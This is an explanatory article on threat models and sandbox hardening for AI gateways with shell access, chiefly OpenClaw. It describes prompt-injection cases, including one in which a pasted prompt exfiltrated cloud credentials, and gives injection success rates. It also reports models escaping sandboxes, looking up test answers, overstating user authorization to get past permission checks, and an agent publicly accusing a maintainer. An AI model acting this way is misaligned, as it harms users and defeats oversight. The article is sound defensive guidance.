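# Threat models for AI gateways with shell access, and what sandbox hardening can guarantee

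## What an AI gateway with shell access is

An AI gateway is a long-running program that connects chat channels such as WhatsApp, Slack or email to a language model and carries out actions on a computer when the model's output calls for them. A gateway has shell access when those actions include shell commands, the instructions people type at a terminal to list files, install software or copy data to another machine. A shell command can do whatever the user account that runs it can do. The gateway's security therefore depends on who can influence the model's output and what that account can access.

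The main example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that the software developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. The Hacker News quotes him describing it as a platform that "runs on your machine and works from the chat apps you already use". Older articles use its earlier names. By OpenClaw's own account, it began as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay" and was then named Clawd (Clawdbot in press reports), a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, until Anthropic asked for a change. It then became Moltbot, and Steinberger settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. At that point the project had more than 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to Business Today's *The lobster sheds its shell for the third time* (2026). *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, gives a later figure of over 330,000.

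A gateway's operator is the person or team that installs and configures it, and the gateway acts with the operator's authority. The host is the computer and user account that the gateway runs on. The agent is the language model together with the loop that lets it call tools and read their results. A tool is any function that the gateway offers to the model, such as reading a file, sending a message or running a command.

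### The parts of a gateway

OpenClaw runs as a single process on the host. This process holds all the chat connections (OpenClaw, *Gateway architecture*), and the operating system's service manager restarts it if it stops. The operator manages it from a desktop app, a web page or the command line. These are part of the control plane, the interface and configuration the operator uses to set sandboxing, tool policy and approvals. On a regular installation, the control plane accepts connections only from the host. The operator can also pair a phone, laptop or server with the gateway. Each paired machine, called a node, offers the gateway functions such as a camera or a shell of its own.

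The language model usually runs elsewhere, on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and does not act on the host directly. The gateway's agent runtime turns the model's output into actions. Wang and colleagues count seven components: the chat interface, the control plane, the runtime, the model, the memory, the places where actions run, and a system of skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts, some written by third parties.

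### From a chat message to a command

Suppose the operator is away from home and writes over WhatsApp that the home server's disk is nearly full, asking what is taking up the space.

The gateway first checks the sender. On most channels, it answers an unknown person's direct message with a pairing code, and OpenClaw does not process the message until the operator approves the request. In groups, it accepts only what is on an allowlist and usually reacts only when someone mentions it. OpenClaw's *Security* notes that a few workspace channels instead trust every member of the workspace by default. The check establishes only who sent the message, so a trusted sender can still forward an email that a stranger wrote.

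Next, the gateway assigns the message to a session, a conversation with its own stored history. According to OpenClaw's *Session management*, all direct messages share one session by default, while each group has its own and each scheduled job starts a new one. Sharing a session suits a single operator who moves between WhatsApp and Telegram. But if several people write to the same agent, the shared session leaks private information, because the history the agent uses to answer Bob includes what Alice wrote in private. The operator can prevent this by giving each sender a separate session.

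The gateway then builds the model's context, the complete input for one call to the model. The model has access to past conversations and the list of available tools only if the gateway includes them. For this reason, freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes this step as the most consequential engineering decision in such a system. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists a base prompt, the prompt text for skills, and instruction files from the agent's working folder as parts of the context. The gateway adds the session's history and the new message. Among the instruction files, AGENTS.md holds operating rules, and MEMORY.md holds long-term notes and belongs only in the operator's private session. The agent needs these notes because, as OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* template tells it, "You wake up fresh each session." A single context can thus contain the operator's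 request, a web page that the agent fetched yesterday, and a note that the agent wrote about that page.

The model now returns either a text reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given parameters. Here it calls OpenClaw's shell tool, `exec`, with a command that lists the largest folders. The runtime decides where to run the command. By default, it uses a sandbox (a restricted environment for the agent's commands) if one is active, and the host otherwise. According to OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, the operator can also direct commands to a paired node. Sandboxing is off by default, so on a fresh installation of the releases that followed version 2026.9.7, the command runs on the host. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that it runs there without an approval prompt.

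The command's output goes back to the runtime, which adds it to the context and calls the model again. The model may return another command, such as one to look inside the largest folder, and the loop continues until the model returns a reply. By default, a single run can last up to 48 hours. The gateway sends the reply to WhatsApp and stores the exchange, including the command output, in the session's transcript. The chat shows the model's text, with short summaries of the tool calls if the operator has switched them on, so the person who asked may never see the output behind the answer.

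### What the host holds, and why a shell joins it

A gateway needs logins for every service it uses, and it stores them where it can easily access them. OpenClaw keeps most of its data in one hidden folder, `~/.openclaw`, and OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises operators to assume that anything in that folder may contain secrets or private data.

| On the host | What it contains |
|---|---|
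| Configuration file | Settings, allowlists, and possibly access tokens for the gateway |
| Channel credentials | Logins such as the one for WhatsApp, and the list of approved senders |
| Shared state database | Access tokens for outside services that the operator has connected |
| Database of each agent | Credentials for the model provider, and session transcripts |
| Workspace | Instruction files and memory files |
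| Sandbox folders | Copies of files that sandboxed commands have read or written |

Without a shell, the gateway's own code limits how each login and tool is used. It uses the WhatsApp login for the WhatsApp connection, and a file tool can refuse to leave the workspace. A shell command bypasses that code and runs directly on the operating system, which treats the command and the gateway as the same user. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* warns that the workspace is only the default starting directory, "not a hard sandbox", because a command can name any other path on the host. Removing the tools that write and edit files does not help, because the shell can write files too. Strict file permissions, which OpenClaw recommends, keep out only other users of the machine.

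On a host without a sandbox, one command can read old transcripts, copy a credential, or add a line to a memory file that later sessions will load as guidance. It can also change the agent's configuration, and OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats anyone who can do that as a trusted operator.

### How it differs from a coding agent at a terminal

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also let a model run shell commands. In basic use, a developer starts the program in a project folder, gives it a task and watches it work. Only the developer can send it messages, although it may read files and web pages that other people wrote.

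A gateway can receive messages from other people, and everyone it admits can use the agent's tools. By OpenClaw's own assessment, most failures occur when someone messages the bot and it does what that person asks, with no exotic exploit involved. Scheduled jobs and webhooks (requests that another program sends when an event occurs) can also start a run when nobody is at the keyboard. The United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes a background process that checks in at regular intervals, sends emails and runs shell commands while its owner sleeps.

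The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a possible example of unattended operation. An account that appeared to run on OpenClaw submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. When the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the submission, the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused him of prejudice. It is uncertain how much of this a person directed, though Willison took the agent to be acting autonomously.

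AI gateways and coding agents differ in degree. Developers also leave coding agents to run unattended, and a gateway that has no scheduled jobs and accepts messages only from its operator is close to a coding agent with a chat window.

### Basic security terms

*Prompt injection* is text that makes the model follow instructions its operator did not intend. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email or a search result. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize a web page that contains hidden instructions to disclose other information from the agent's context. If the agent has a shell, an attacker can instead hide instructions to run a command. Steinberger called prompt injection "an industry-wide unsolved problem" in his renaming announcement, reproduced in the blog post *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026).

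A *security boundary* is a separation meant to hold against a determined adversary, so crossing it counts as a vulnerability. A *guardrail* reduces mistakes or abuse but isn't meant to withstand such an adversary. OpenClaw classifies its optional approval prompts, which ask a person before a command runs, as guardrails. For example, a person might read and approve a script that then loads a second file nobody has read. OpenClaw directs operators who need strong boundaries to sandboxing and separate hosts.

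Sandboxes vary in strength. A *container* gives a group of processes its own view of files, processes and network, but these processes share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine. A *virtual machine* runs a second operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. An attacker inside a container who knows of a flaw in the Linux kernel can use it to attack the host directly. Inside a virtual machine, the same flaw gives control of only the guest system, and the attacker needs another flaw, in the software that simulates the hardware, to reach the host. Neither kind of sandbox protects host resources that are deliberately shared with it, such as a directory made visible inside a container by a *bind mount*.

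*Egress* is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. Uploading a private file to a stranger's server requires egress, so it fails in OpenClaw's default container, which has no network. But a command can still leak the file by printing it, because the gateway sends the command's output to the model provider and perhaps into a chat.

The *blast radius* is the most damage possible if the agent is manipulated or makes a mistake. An agent that can only read a calendar might reveal the operator's appointments. If the agent has a shell on the operator's laptop, the same injected sentence could expose or destroy every file and saved login. OpenClaw advises operators to assume that manipulation of the model will sometimes succeed and to keep the blast radius small. Much of this work is *hardening*, which means changing settings or code so that a system exposes less and is harder to break. Hardening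 starts from a *threat model*, a statement of what needs protection, from whom, under which assumptions, and what the operator has chosen to leave out.

### Three layers of control

An operator can limit a gateway at three points. The *sandbox* limits where commands act. If the agent's job is to delete old log files, a container that can see only the log folder keeps every command away from the transcripts and the WhatsApp login, but a mistaken command can still delete this morning's logs along with last year's. *Capability restriction* limits what the agent can ask for by withholding a tool, credential, command or network route, so that the agent cannot use it whatever the model returns. For example, if the operator withholds the email tool, the agent cannot use it to send the logs to anyone. OpenClaw keeps this setting separate from the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*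 specifies that "elevated" mode moves a shell command out of the sandbox and onto the host but grants no additional tools. An *effect check* examines what happened, using a component that the agent cannot alter and evidence that the agent did not write. It compares the folder before and after the job with what the operator permitted, so it can detect that this morning's logs are gone even if the agent reported success. The logs are still lost unless the check can hold the deletion back until it has passed, or there is a copy to restore.

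## Writing the threat model: whom to trust, what to protect, what counts as a breach

Before choosing among these controls, an operator has to work out what they could lose, who can send the agent messages, what else the agent reads, who can change its configuration, which failures to plan for and which risks to accept. OpenClaw's published answers to these questions changed considerably between December 2025 and September 2026.

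### What there is to lose

OpenClaw's first security page, from 3 December 2025, described a leak on the project's first day. A friendly tester asked the agent to run `find ~`, which lists every file in the user's home directory, and share the output. The agent posted the whole list to a group chat. The list included no file contents, but OpenClaw pointed out that directory names alone reveal projects, tools and the system's layout.

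To identify assets beyond passwords and documents, it helps to start from what an attacker might want. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of OpenClaw, lists five goals: stealing credentials, keeping lasting access, copying data out, taking over the system and using up its resources. An attacker who wants lasting access could target startup scripts and scheduled jobs, which may hold no secrets but determine what runs later. Using up resources can increase the operator's bill from the model provider. OpenClaw's security programme page adds the operator's reputation as something to protect, since the agent can send messages in the operator's name.

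The operator should also note which losses are reversible. They can revoke a stolen token or restore a folder from a backup, but they cannot take back a customer list that has been copied to a stranger's server.

### Who can send messages

The December page ranked people and the agent by trust. The owner had full trust. The agent came next, with the note "Trust but verify", followed by friends on the allowlist, who had limited trust, and strangers, who had none.

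It was less clear how a gateway could give someone limited trust. The page recommended an allowlist of phone numbers, a separate number for the bot, and replies in groups only when someone mentioned it. These settings determine whether the agent answers a person at all. To make the agent treat a friend differently from the owner, the page offered rules to paste into its prompt, such as never showing directory listings to strangers. Such a rule works only if the agent keeps following it whatever people write next. In the page's own example, headed "Find the Truth", a tester told the agent that its owner, Peter, might be lying to it and invited it to look for clues on the hard disk. In January 2026, OpenClaw added a firmer separation with an option to run every session except the main one in a container.

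By September 2026, the ranking was gone. OpenClaw now supports one trust boundary per gateway, which means a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent that has tools shares its authority to use them. For example, if the agent can deploy the company's website, anyone who can message the agent can deploy it too. People who might attack each other need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system users or on separate hosts.

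Some gateway features that appear to separate users do not isolate them from one another. A session key only routes messages to the right conversation. By default, an unsandboxed agent with tools can list, search and read the sessions of every agent on the gateway, including other people's transcripts. A sandboxed session can access only itself and the sessions it started, but unsandboxed agents can still read its transcript. The operator can narrow this access and give teammates named roles with different rights. OpenClaw describes these roles as guardrails for collaboration and still directs operators with hostile users to run separate gateways.

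### What the agent reads

An allowlist of senders does not cover the people who write the emails, web pages and files that the agent reads. Shan and colleagues call these people remote attackers. They have no access to the machine and may never exchange a message with the agent. They submit a code change with hostile documentation, send an email or publish a web page, and wait for the agent to read it.

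The operator should therefore sort content by who can write it, whichever tool fetches it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still load a project description that contains hostile instructions. A folder that only employees can edit warrants more trust than a public bug tracker, even if the agent reads both with the same tool.

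Text from a trusted sender can also be hostile. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. The attack succeeded in 24 of 25 repetitions. The model's defences look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but this instruction came from the user. When staff later discussed the prompt on Slack, someone noticed that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the prompt might reach them too.

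A gateway in a team chat has the same problem whenever someone forwards a message and asks the bot to deal with it.

### Who can change the configuration

OpenClaw treats anyone who can edit its configuration as a trusted operator, which can include more people than the operator intends. According to OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, anyone who holds the gateway's shared token or password has full operator access, including through the web endpoints that other programs use. A plugin runs inside the gateway's process, so installing one gives its author's code the same trust as any other program on the host. OpenClaw also treats anyone who can edit the agent's memory files as already inside the trust boundary.

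Shan and colleagues include a local attacker who has a user account on the machine and can create files, change shell settings or plant links that lead out of the workspace. OpenClaw's model excludes this attacker if the gateway runs under that account, because it treats the same person as an operator. Shan and colleagues also describe a sophisticated attacker who combines remote and local methods, for instance by using an injected instruction to gain a foothold and then making it permanent.

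This combination exposes a weak point in OpenClaw's rule. An agent with a shell on the host can edit its own memory and configuration, so a stranger's email could lead the agent to change files that OpenClaw reserves for trusted people. An operator who adopts the rule has to keep the configuration out of the agent's reach and decide how far the host should rely on files the agent wrote. Shan and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot modify OpenClaw's source code. On a host without a sandbox, this holds only if the agent's account has no permission to change the installed program.

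### Which failures to assume

Attackers are only one cause of harm. Anthropic sorts the risks of its agents into three categories:

- **User misuse:** someone directs the agent to do harm, out of malice or carelessness. The person may want to get around an annoying check, or may run a destructive command without understanding it.
- **Model misbehaviour:** the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for.
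- **External attackers:** someone attacks through content, tools or the network, whether by prompt injection or by conventional attacks on the software around the model.

The `find ~` incident belongs under careless use, since the tester was friendly and the agent did what the tester asked. Shan and colleagues, who classify attackers by their access, have no category for careless use or for an agent that goes wrong unprompted.

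A threat model should list model misbehaviour separately because controls on senders don't prevent it. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It thinks better models make fewer obvious mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In these and similar cases, which occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, the model was trying to finish the user's task.

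The likelihood of misuse depends on who the users are. A developer can usually tell what a shell command will delete, while an office worker may not. Anthropic concludes that these two users have different threat models and need different degrees of isolation. If an operator plans to have people approve commands, the threat model should state that those people can judge the commands.

A limit on the environment works whether a command comes from a careless colleague, a model that goes beyond its task, or a stranger. For example, a command in the sandbox cannot copy out a credential that was never placed there.

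### Why the model comes last

OpenClaw advises operators to make decisions in this order: "Identity first", "Scope next", "Model last". Identity is who can talk to the bot, and scope is where it can act and with which tools. The model comes last because OpenClaw assumes someone will manipulate it. Test results support this assumption, although they have improved greatly.

Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 5 to 6% of the time when they had 100 attempts and could adapt them. If attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 9.5% for *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100.

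The table shows this calculation alongside published figures for three models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 5 figures come from The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The tests differed, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
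|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

Rounding could explain the gap for Opus 4.7, since a true rate of 0.05% would give 4.9% after 100 attempts, but it cannot explain the gap for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts. A likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Attacks succeed early on the easy ones, and later attempts mostly fail against the hard ones. This does not help an individual operator much, because they do not know which kind of target their own gateway is.

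The choice of model strongly affects how often prompt injection succeeds. On Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Space Lab gives 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same comparison. The route of attack also matters. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat succeeded, compared with 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that an agent processed, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenClaw warns that weaker models are generally easier to manipulate, and recommends strong, modern ones for any agent that has tools. Cheap models are improving too, including Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's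 new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

Safeguards around the model also affect how often attacks succeed. Attacks on a browser agent using Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and in 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*. For Opus 5, The Space Lab reports 3.7% without safeguards and no successes in 129 scenarios with them. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The safeguards screened what the model read and reviewed risky actions before they ran. An operator who uses the same model through another gateway should check whether that gateway has comparable safeguards.

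A model can also resist hidden instructions well and still not be cautious enough with the person chatting with it. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model to date on the external injection benchmark, yet it accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but in agent tests without the production safeguards it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Someone who talks the agent into exploring the hard disk, as in "Find the Truth", exploits this lack of caution towards the user.

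Even a low success rate matters because repeated attempts are easy to make. At 0.2% per attempt, an attacker who sent one email to each of 10,000 gateways would hijack about 20 of them, if the benchmark's rate carried over. Attacks also keep changing. In *FrontierBreach*, the security vendor PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in the matter, claims to have successfully attacked frontier models from every provider. Willison (2026) discusses a public assistant that withstood 6,000 injection attempts. He accepts that training has made such attacks much harder, but still advises against any deployment in which one success could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might get through.

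### What does not count as a vulnerability

A threat model also has to list what it leaves out. OpenClaw added a section on this to its security policy on 30 January 2026. An early version listed only three exclusions: exposing the gateway to the public internet, using it in ways the documentation advises against, and "Prompt injection attacks".

The last exclusion was too broad. If an injected email leads to a command that escapes an active sandbox, the sandbox has a defect that needs repair, however the attack began. OpenClaw (2026) later narrowed the exclusion to attacks that use only prompt injection and don't bypass any policy, authentication or sandbox.

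Suppose an operator lets the agent read files and send email, and a stranger's message gets it to email out a private file. The model's response to the message was wrong, but the gateway's code did what the configuration allowed. OpenClaw closes reports of this kind without action because no boundary in its software failed. The same reasoning applies to the rest of its long list of excluded reports.

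| Finding | Why OpenClaw closes the report | What would make it a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| An email persuades the agent to misuse a tool it has | OpenClaw does not trust the model | The agent uses a tool that the policy denies it |
| One user reads another's transcript | All users of a gateway share one trust boundary | An outsider gets in without authentication |
| A plugin steals credentials | The operator chose to install it | The plugin loads without the operator's consent |
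| False entries in a memory file mislead the agent | Only trusted people should be able to edit the file | An outsider gains write access by bypassing a boundary |
| A command runs on the host while sandboxing is off | This is the documented default | The command reaches the host from an active sandbox |

OpenClaw also excludes reports about settings whose names begin with "dangerous" and reports claiming that an approval prompt did not account for everything a script might load.

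The main argument for this scoping is that it lets maintainers judge reports. A researcher has to name the boundary that failed, show the failure on a specific version, and confirm that the attack does not depend on hostile operators sharing a gateway. A maintainer can then reproduce the problem, fix it and test the fix, which isn't possible with a report that only says "the model can be fooled." OpenClaw says it receives many findings from AI-driven scanners, and it has no budget to pay for reports. Operators can also learn from a published limit which protection they must supply themselves.

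The case against it is that users may expect protection that the model excludes, and OpenClaw has given them reason to. In May 2026, OpenClaw's security programme page included the sentence "Nothing is out of scope." This refers to which parts of the product the programme covers, but a reader could easily take it for a promise about attacks. The same page stated that the gateway refuses shell commands by default unless they are on an allowlist or the user approves them. In the trust model of September 2026, the default is to run commands on the host without asking. Even the security policy describes approval prompts inconsistently, as a source of security boundaries in one paragraph and as guardrails in another.

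When OpenClaw closes a finding without action, there is no fix to install, so an operator who judges safety by whether the software is up to date will get no warning of it. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* rates one of these risks, attackers manipulating the agent gradually over many messages, as "High". The two assessments are compatible because the Alliance rates the danger to a deployment, while OpenClaw decides whether its code needs a repair.

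Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (July 2026 version) draws a similar line for Hermes Agent, another self-hosted gateway, and explains it more plainly: "The only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system." The policy treats approval prompts, scanners and tool allowlists inside the agent's process as useful, but it does not count defeating them, or prompt injection alone, as a vulnerability. It also treats everyone the operator admits as equally trusted. OpenClaw gives its own controls more weight, since it accepts reports of bypassed tool policies or allowlists.

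Nous Research handles the problem of expectations better. It accepts a report as a security issue if the software behaves contrary to its documentation or to what an operator could reasonably expect. It also explains that "out of scope" findings may still be worth reporting, and invites people to file them as ordinary issues. However, its documents are also inconsistent, since the Hermes Agent documentation describes command approval as one of the product's security boundaries.

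The scoping is sound as a rule for deciding which reports need a code change, but it covers only part of what can go wrong. For each exclusion, the operator has to choose a control or accept the risk. Academic tests can fill some of the gap. Shan and colleagues focus on whether hostile text leads to dangerous tool calls and leave out flaws in OpenClaw's code, which are within the project's reporting scope.

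### One team, two gateways

A five-person software company might use OpenClaw in Slack to answer questions about its documents, run scripts on its code and summarize customer emails. All five people are allowed to see this material, and one of them administers the gateway. Under OpenClaw's guidance, a shared agent like this is valid if its users belong to the same trust boundary and use it strictly for business. The guidance also calls for a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container for the bot, with its own accounts and no personal logins.

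The manager now wants the bot to prepare the payroll, which only she may see.

| Asset | Adversary | Assumption | Control | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and documents | A stranger who emails the company | Some injected instructions will work | Commands run in a sandbox without network access, and the agent that reads email has no shell | Misleading summaries of emails |
| The bot's logins | A stranger whose prompt a colleague pastes into the chat | The model will obey the colleague | The sandbox contains no credentials, and the bot's accounts have few rights | Misuse of those rights until the administrator revokes them |
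| Conversations with the bot | A curious colleague | All five may read each other's work messages | The team keeps private matters out of the chat | Colleagues read each other's transcripts |
| Gateway configuration | An agent that follows injected text | Only the administrator can log in to the host | The configuration stays outside the sandbox | Mistakes by the administrator |
| Payroll | Any of the other four | They could get the data by asking the bot | A second gateway admits only the manager | Injected text makes the manager's own agent leak the data |

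The first four rows can share one gateway, but the payroll needs a separate one because the other four people could direct an agent that has access to it. By default, other agents on the gateway can read the manager's transcripts, so giving her a private session would not protect the payroll. Restricting session access would close that route, but the payroll files and the login for the payroll service would still be on a gateway that serves all five people. The administrator can test each asset by asking whether the company would hand it directly to everyone who can message the bot. If the answer is no for even one person, the asset belongs on a different gateway.

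The second gateway also needs its own credentials and its own operating-system user or host. If both gateways run under one account, a command the first runs on the host can read the second's files.

A new colleague can make a separate gateway necessary, just as a new asset can. A contractor hired for a month to repair the company's website should not see the customers' emails. But if the gateway accepts every member of the Slack workspace, adding him to Slack may be enough to let him use the bot. The administrator should check this before the contractor joins. If he needs a bot for his work, he should have a separate gateway that holds only the website's code.

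## Setting up the sandbox and stating what it guarantees

A separate gateway for each group of people limits who can direct an agent, and a sandbox limits what that agent's commands can reach.

These limits have to come from the operating system. A gateway can inspect a command before it runs, but if that command starts a second program, the gateway cannot see or control what the second program does. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which draws on its AI Red Team's work, notes that attackers often use this gap to reach a restricted program through a permitted one. Operating system limits cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

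A program opens files and network connections through system calls, which are requests to the kernel. Sandboxes differ in how they restrict these requests and in which kernel handles them.

### How each kind of sandbox enforces its limits

An *operating-system profile* applies rules to a process and everything it starts. macOS has a built-in mechanism for this called Seatbelt. On Linux, a small program called bubblewrap starts the command with a restricted view of the machine. Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime uses both, as Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains. The operator lists the permitted folders and internet domains in a configuration file, and an attempt to open a file anywhere else fails. Network traffic must go through a proxy program that forwards requests only to the listed domains, and any connection to an outside host that skips the proxy fails. By default,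 the proxy relies on the hostname the command supplies and does not decrypt the traffic to check it.

A *container* starts from an image, a packaged set of files that usually includes a small Linux system. A Linux feature called namespaces gives it a separate view of the machine. Several further settings restrict what its processes can do:

- **Dropped capabilities:** Linux divides the powers of the administrator account, root, into units called capabilities, such as the power to change network settings. A container can run without any of them.
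- **System-call filter:** a filter called seccomp blocks selected system calls. Docker's default filter blocks about 44, and a custom one can block more.
- **No new privileges:** some programs run with their owner's rights instead of those of the person who starts them. This setting stops a process from gaining rights that way.
- **Read-only root:** processes cannot change the files that came with the image. They can write to temporary folders in memory, which disappear when the container stops.

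Limits on memory and process count also prevent a runaway command from exhausting the host's resources. Each of these protections is a separate option, which is why Anthropic rates the strength of container isolation as "setup dependent".

gVisor intercepts a container's system calls before they reach the host's kernel and handles most of them in its own code, which runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel. Malicious code would first have to exploit a flaw in gVisor, and would then have only limited access to the host's kernel. Pure computation runs at nearly full speed under gVisor, but a job that opens and closes thousands of small files, such as a search through a large code folder, may take many times longer.

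A *virtual machine* has its own kernel, so its security depends mainly on the software that runs it (the hypervisor) and the code that imitates devices such as disks and network cards. Firecracker, a hypervisor for small virtual machines, omits most of this device code to leave less to attack.

| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | Cost, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system profile | The kernel and the files that the profile permits | Very low overhead and simple setup |
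| Container | The kernel and any mounted folders | Low overhead, but more to configure |
| gVisor | Limited access to the kernel, and any mounted folders | Simple system calls take about twice as long; heavy opening and closing of files can be 10 to 200 times slower |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, the hardware and any mounted folders | High overhead in general, though Firecracker starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory |

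Anthropic and NVIDIA disagree slightly about the last two rows. NVIDIA recommends full virtualization and considers gVisor better than a shared kernel but potentially weaker than a virtual machine. Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent when set up correctly, and warns that a virtual machine is not automatically safer. NVIDIA adds that the overhead of virtualization is often small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for the model.

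### OpenClaw's settings and their defaults

Sandboxing was off by default in version 2026.6.9, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, and it still is in the releases that followed version 2026.9.7.

If the operator turns sandboxing on without choosing a backend, OpenClaw uses Docker. The default container has no network, a read-only root filesystem, no capabilities and a non-root user. According to OpenClaw's *Docker backend*, it also prevents processes from gaining new privileges. The operator has to build the image beforehand. If it is missing, the command fails with build instructions, and OpenClaw does not substitute another image.

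**Mode** determines which sessions run in a sandbox. `off` means none, `all` means every session, and `non-main` means every session except the agent's main one. `non-main` is meant to let the owner manage the host from a private chat while groups get a container. But direct messages share the main session by default, so a friend who messages the agent directly could have commands run on the host.

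Newer releases let the operator require a sandbox for a named role. OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* specifies that this requirement overrides the mode for new sessions that people in that role create. If the backend is unavailable, their commands do not run.

**Scope** determines how many containers there are. With `session`, each conversation gets its own. With `agent`, the default in version 2026.6.9, all of an agent's sandboxed conversations share one. With `shared`, all sandboxed sessions on the gateway share one. Under `agent` scope, if the agent extracts a customer list into a temporary folder for one group, a command from another group can read the file for as long as the container keeps running. NVIDIA recommends destroying and recreating sandboxes regularly because such leftovers accumulate. Under `shared` scope, OpenClaw also ignores container settings for individual agents,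 so stricter settings for one agent have no effect.

**Workspace access** determines whether commands can use the agent's working folder, which also holds its instruction and memory files.

- `none`, the default, gives commands a separate folder, into which OpenClaw copies the skills they may use.
- `ro` makes the agent's workspace visible but read-only, and disables the tools that write and edit files.
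- `rw` lets commands change the workspace, so their changes appear on the host and may influence later sessions.

OpenClaw also copies incoming attachments into the sandbox.

**Backend** determines what provides the sandbox. Docker and Podman both run containers on the gateway's own machine and use the same OpenClaw settings. Podman can run without root rights on the host, and OpenClaw's *Podman backend* notes that the backend then refuses to run the container's processes as root. Knowing which container engine is used is not enough to judge the isolation, because OpenClaw's Podman containers have no network by default, while the backend in Open Data Hub's *Podman Backend*, which documents a different project, uses the host's network.

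The SSH backend runs commands on another machine over SSH, a remote-login protocol. OpenClaw copies the workspace there once and doesn't copy later changes back. This keeps commands away from the gateway's files, but the Docker settings don't apply. As a result, `network: "none"` has no effect, and commands can connect to whatever the other machine can reach.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox system for agents, enforces a written policy. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, a package that combines OpenShell with OpenClaw. NemoClaw's baseline policy covers files and network access, and the operator decides whether to approve additional destinations. The starting list includes GitHub, Telegram and the npm package registry, so it permits much more network access than Docker's default of no network. In OpenShell's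 default `mirror` mode, OpenClaw copies the workspace into the sandbox before each command and copies it back afterwards, so any changes the command makes to workspace files also reach the host.

Network access is off by default for local containers. OpenClaw blocks containers from using the host's network, and lets one join another container's network only if the operator sets an override whose name begins with "dangerously". A browser needs network access, so OpenClaw's optional sandboxed browser runs in a separate container on its own network. The shell remains offline, but the agent can use both, so it could read a document with a shell command and type its contents into a web form.

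### What stays outside

The gateway process always runs outside the sandbox and starts the containers, so anyone who takes control of it doesn't need to escape from a container.

While a sandbox is active, the model can't run a command on the host just by naming the host as its target. The operator can make an exception for chosen senders by enabling *elevated* execution. Elevated commands run on the host, possibly after an approval prompt, which the `full` setting skips. OpenClaw blocks elevated execution only for sessions whose role requires a sandbox.

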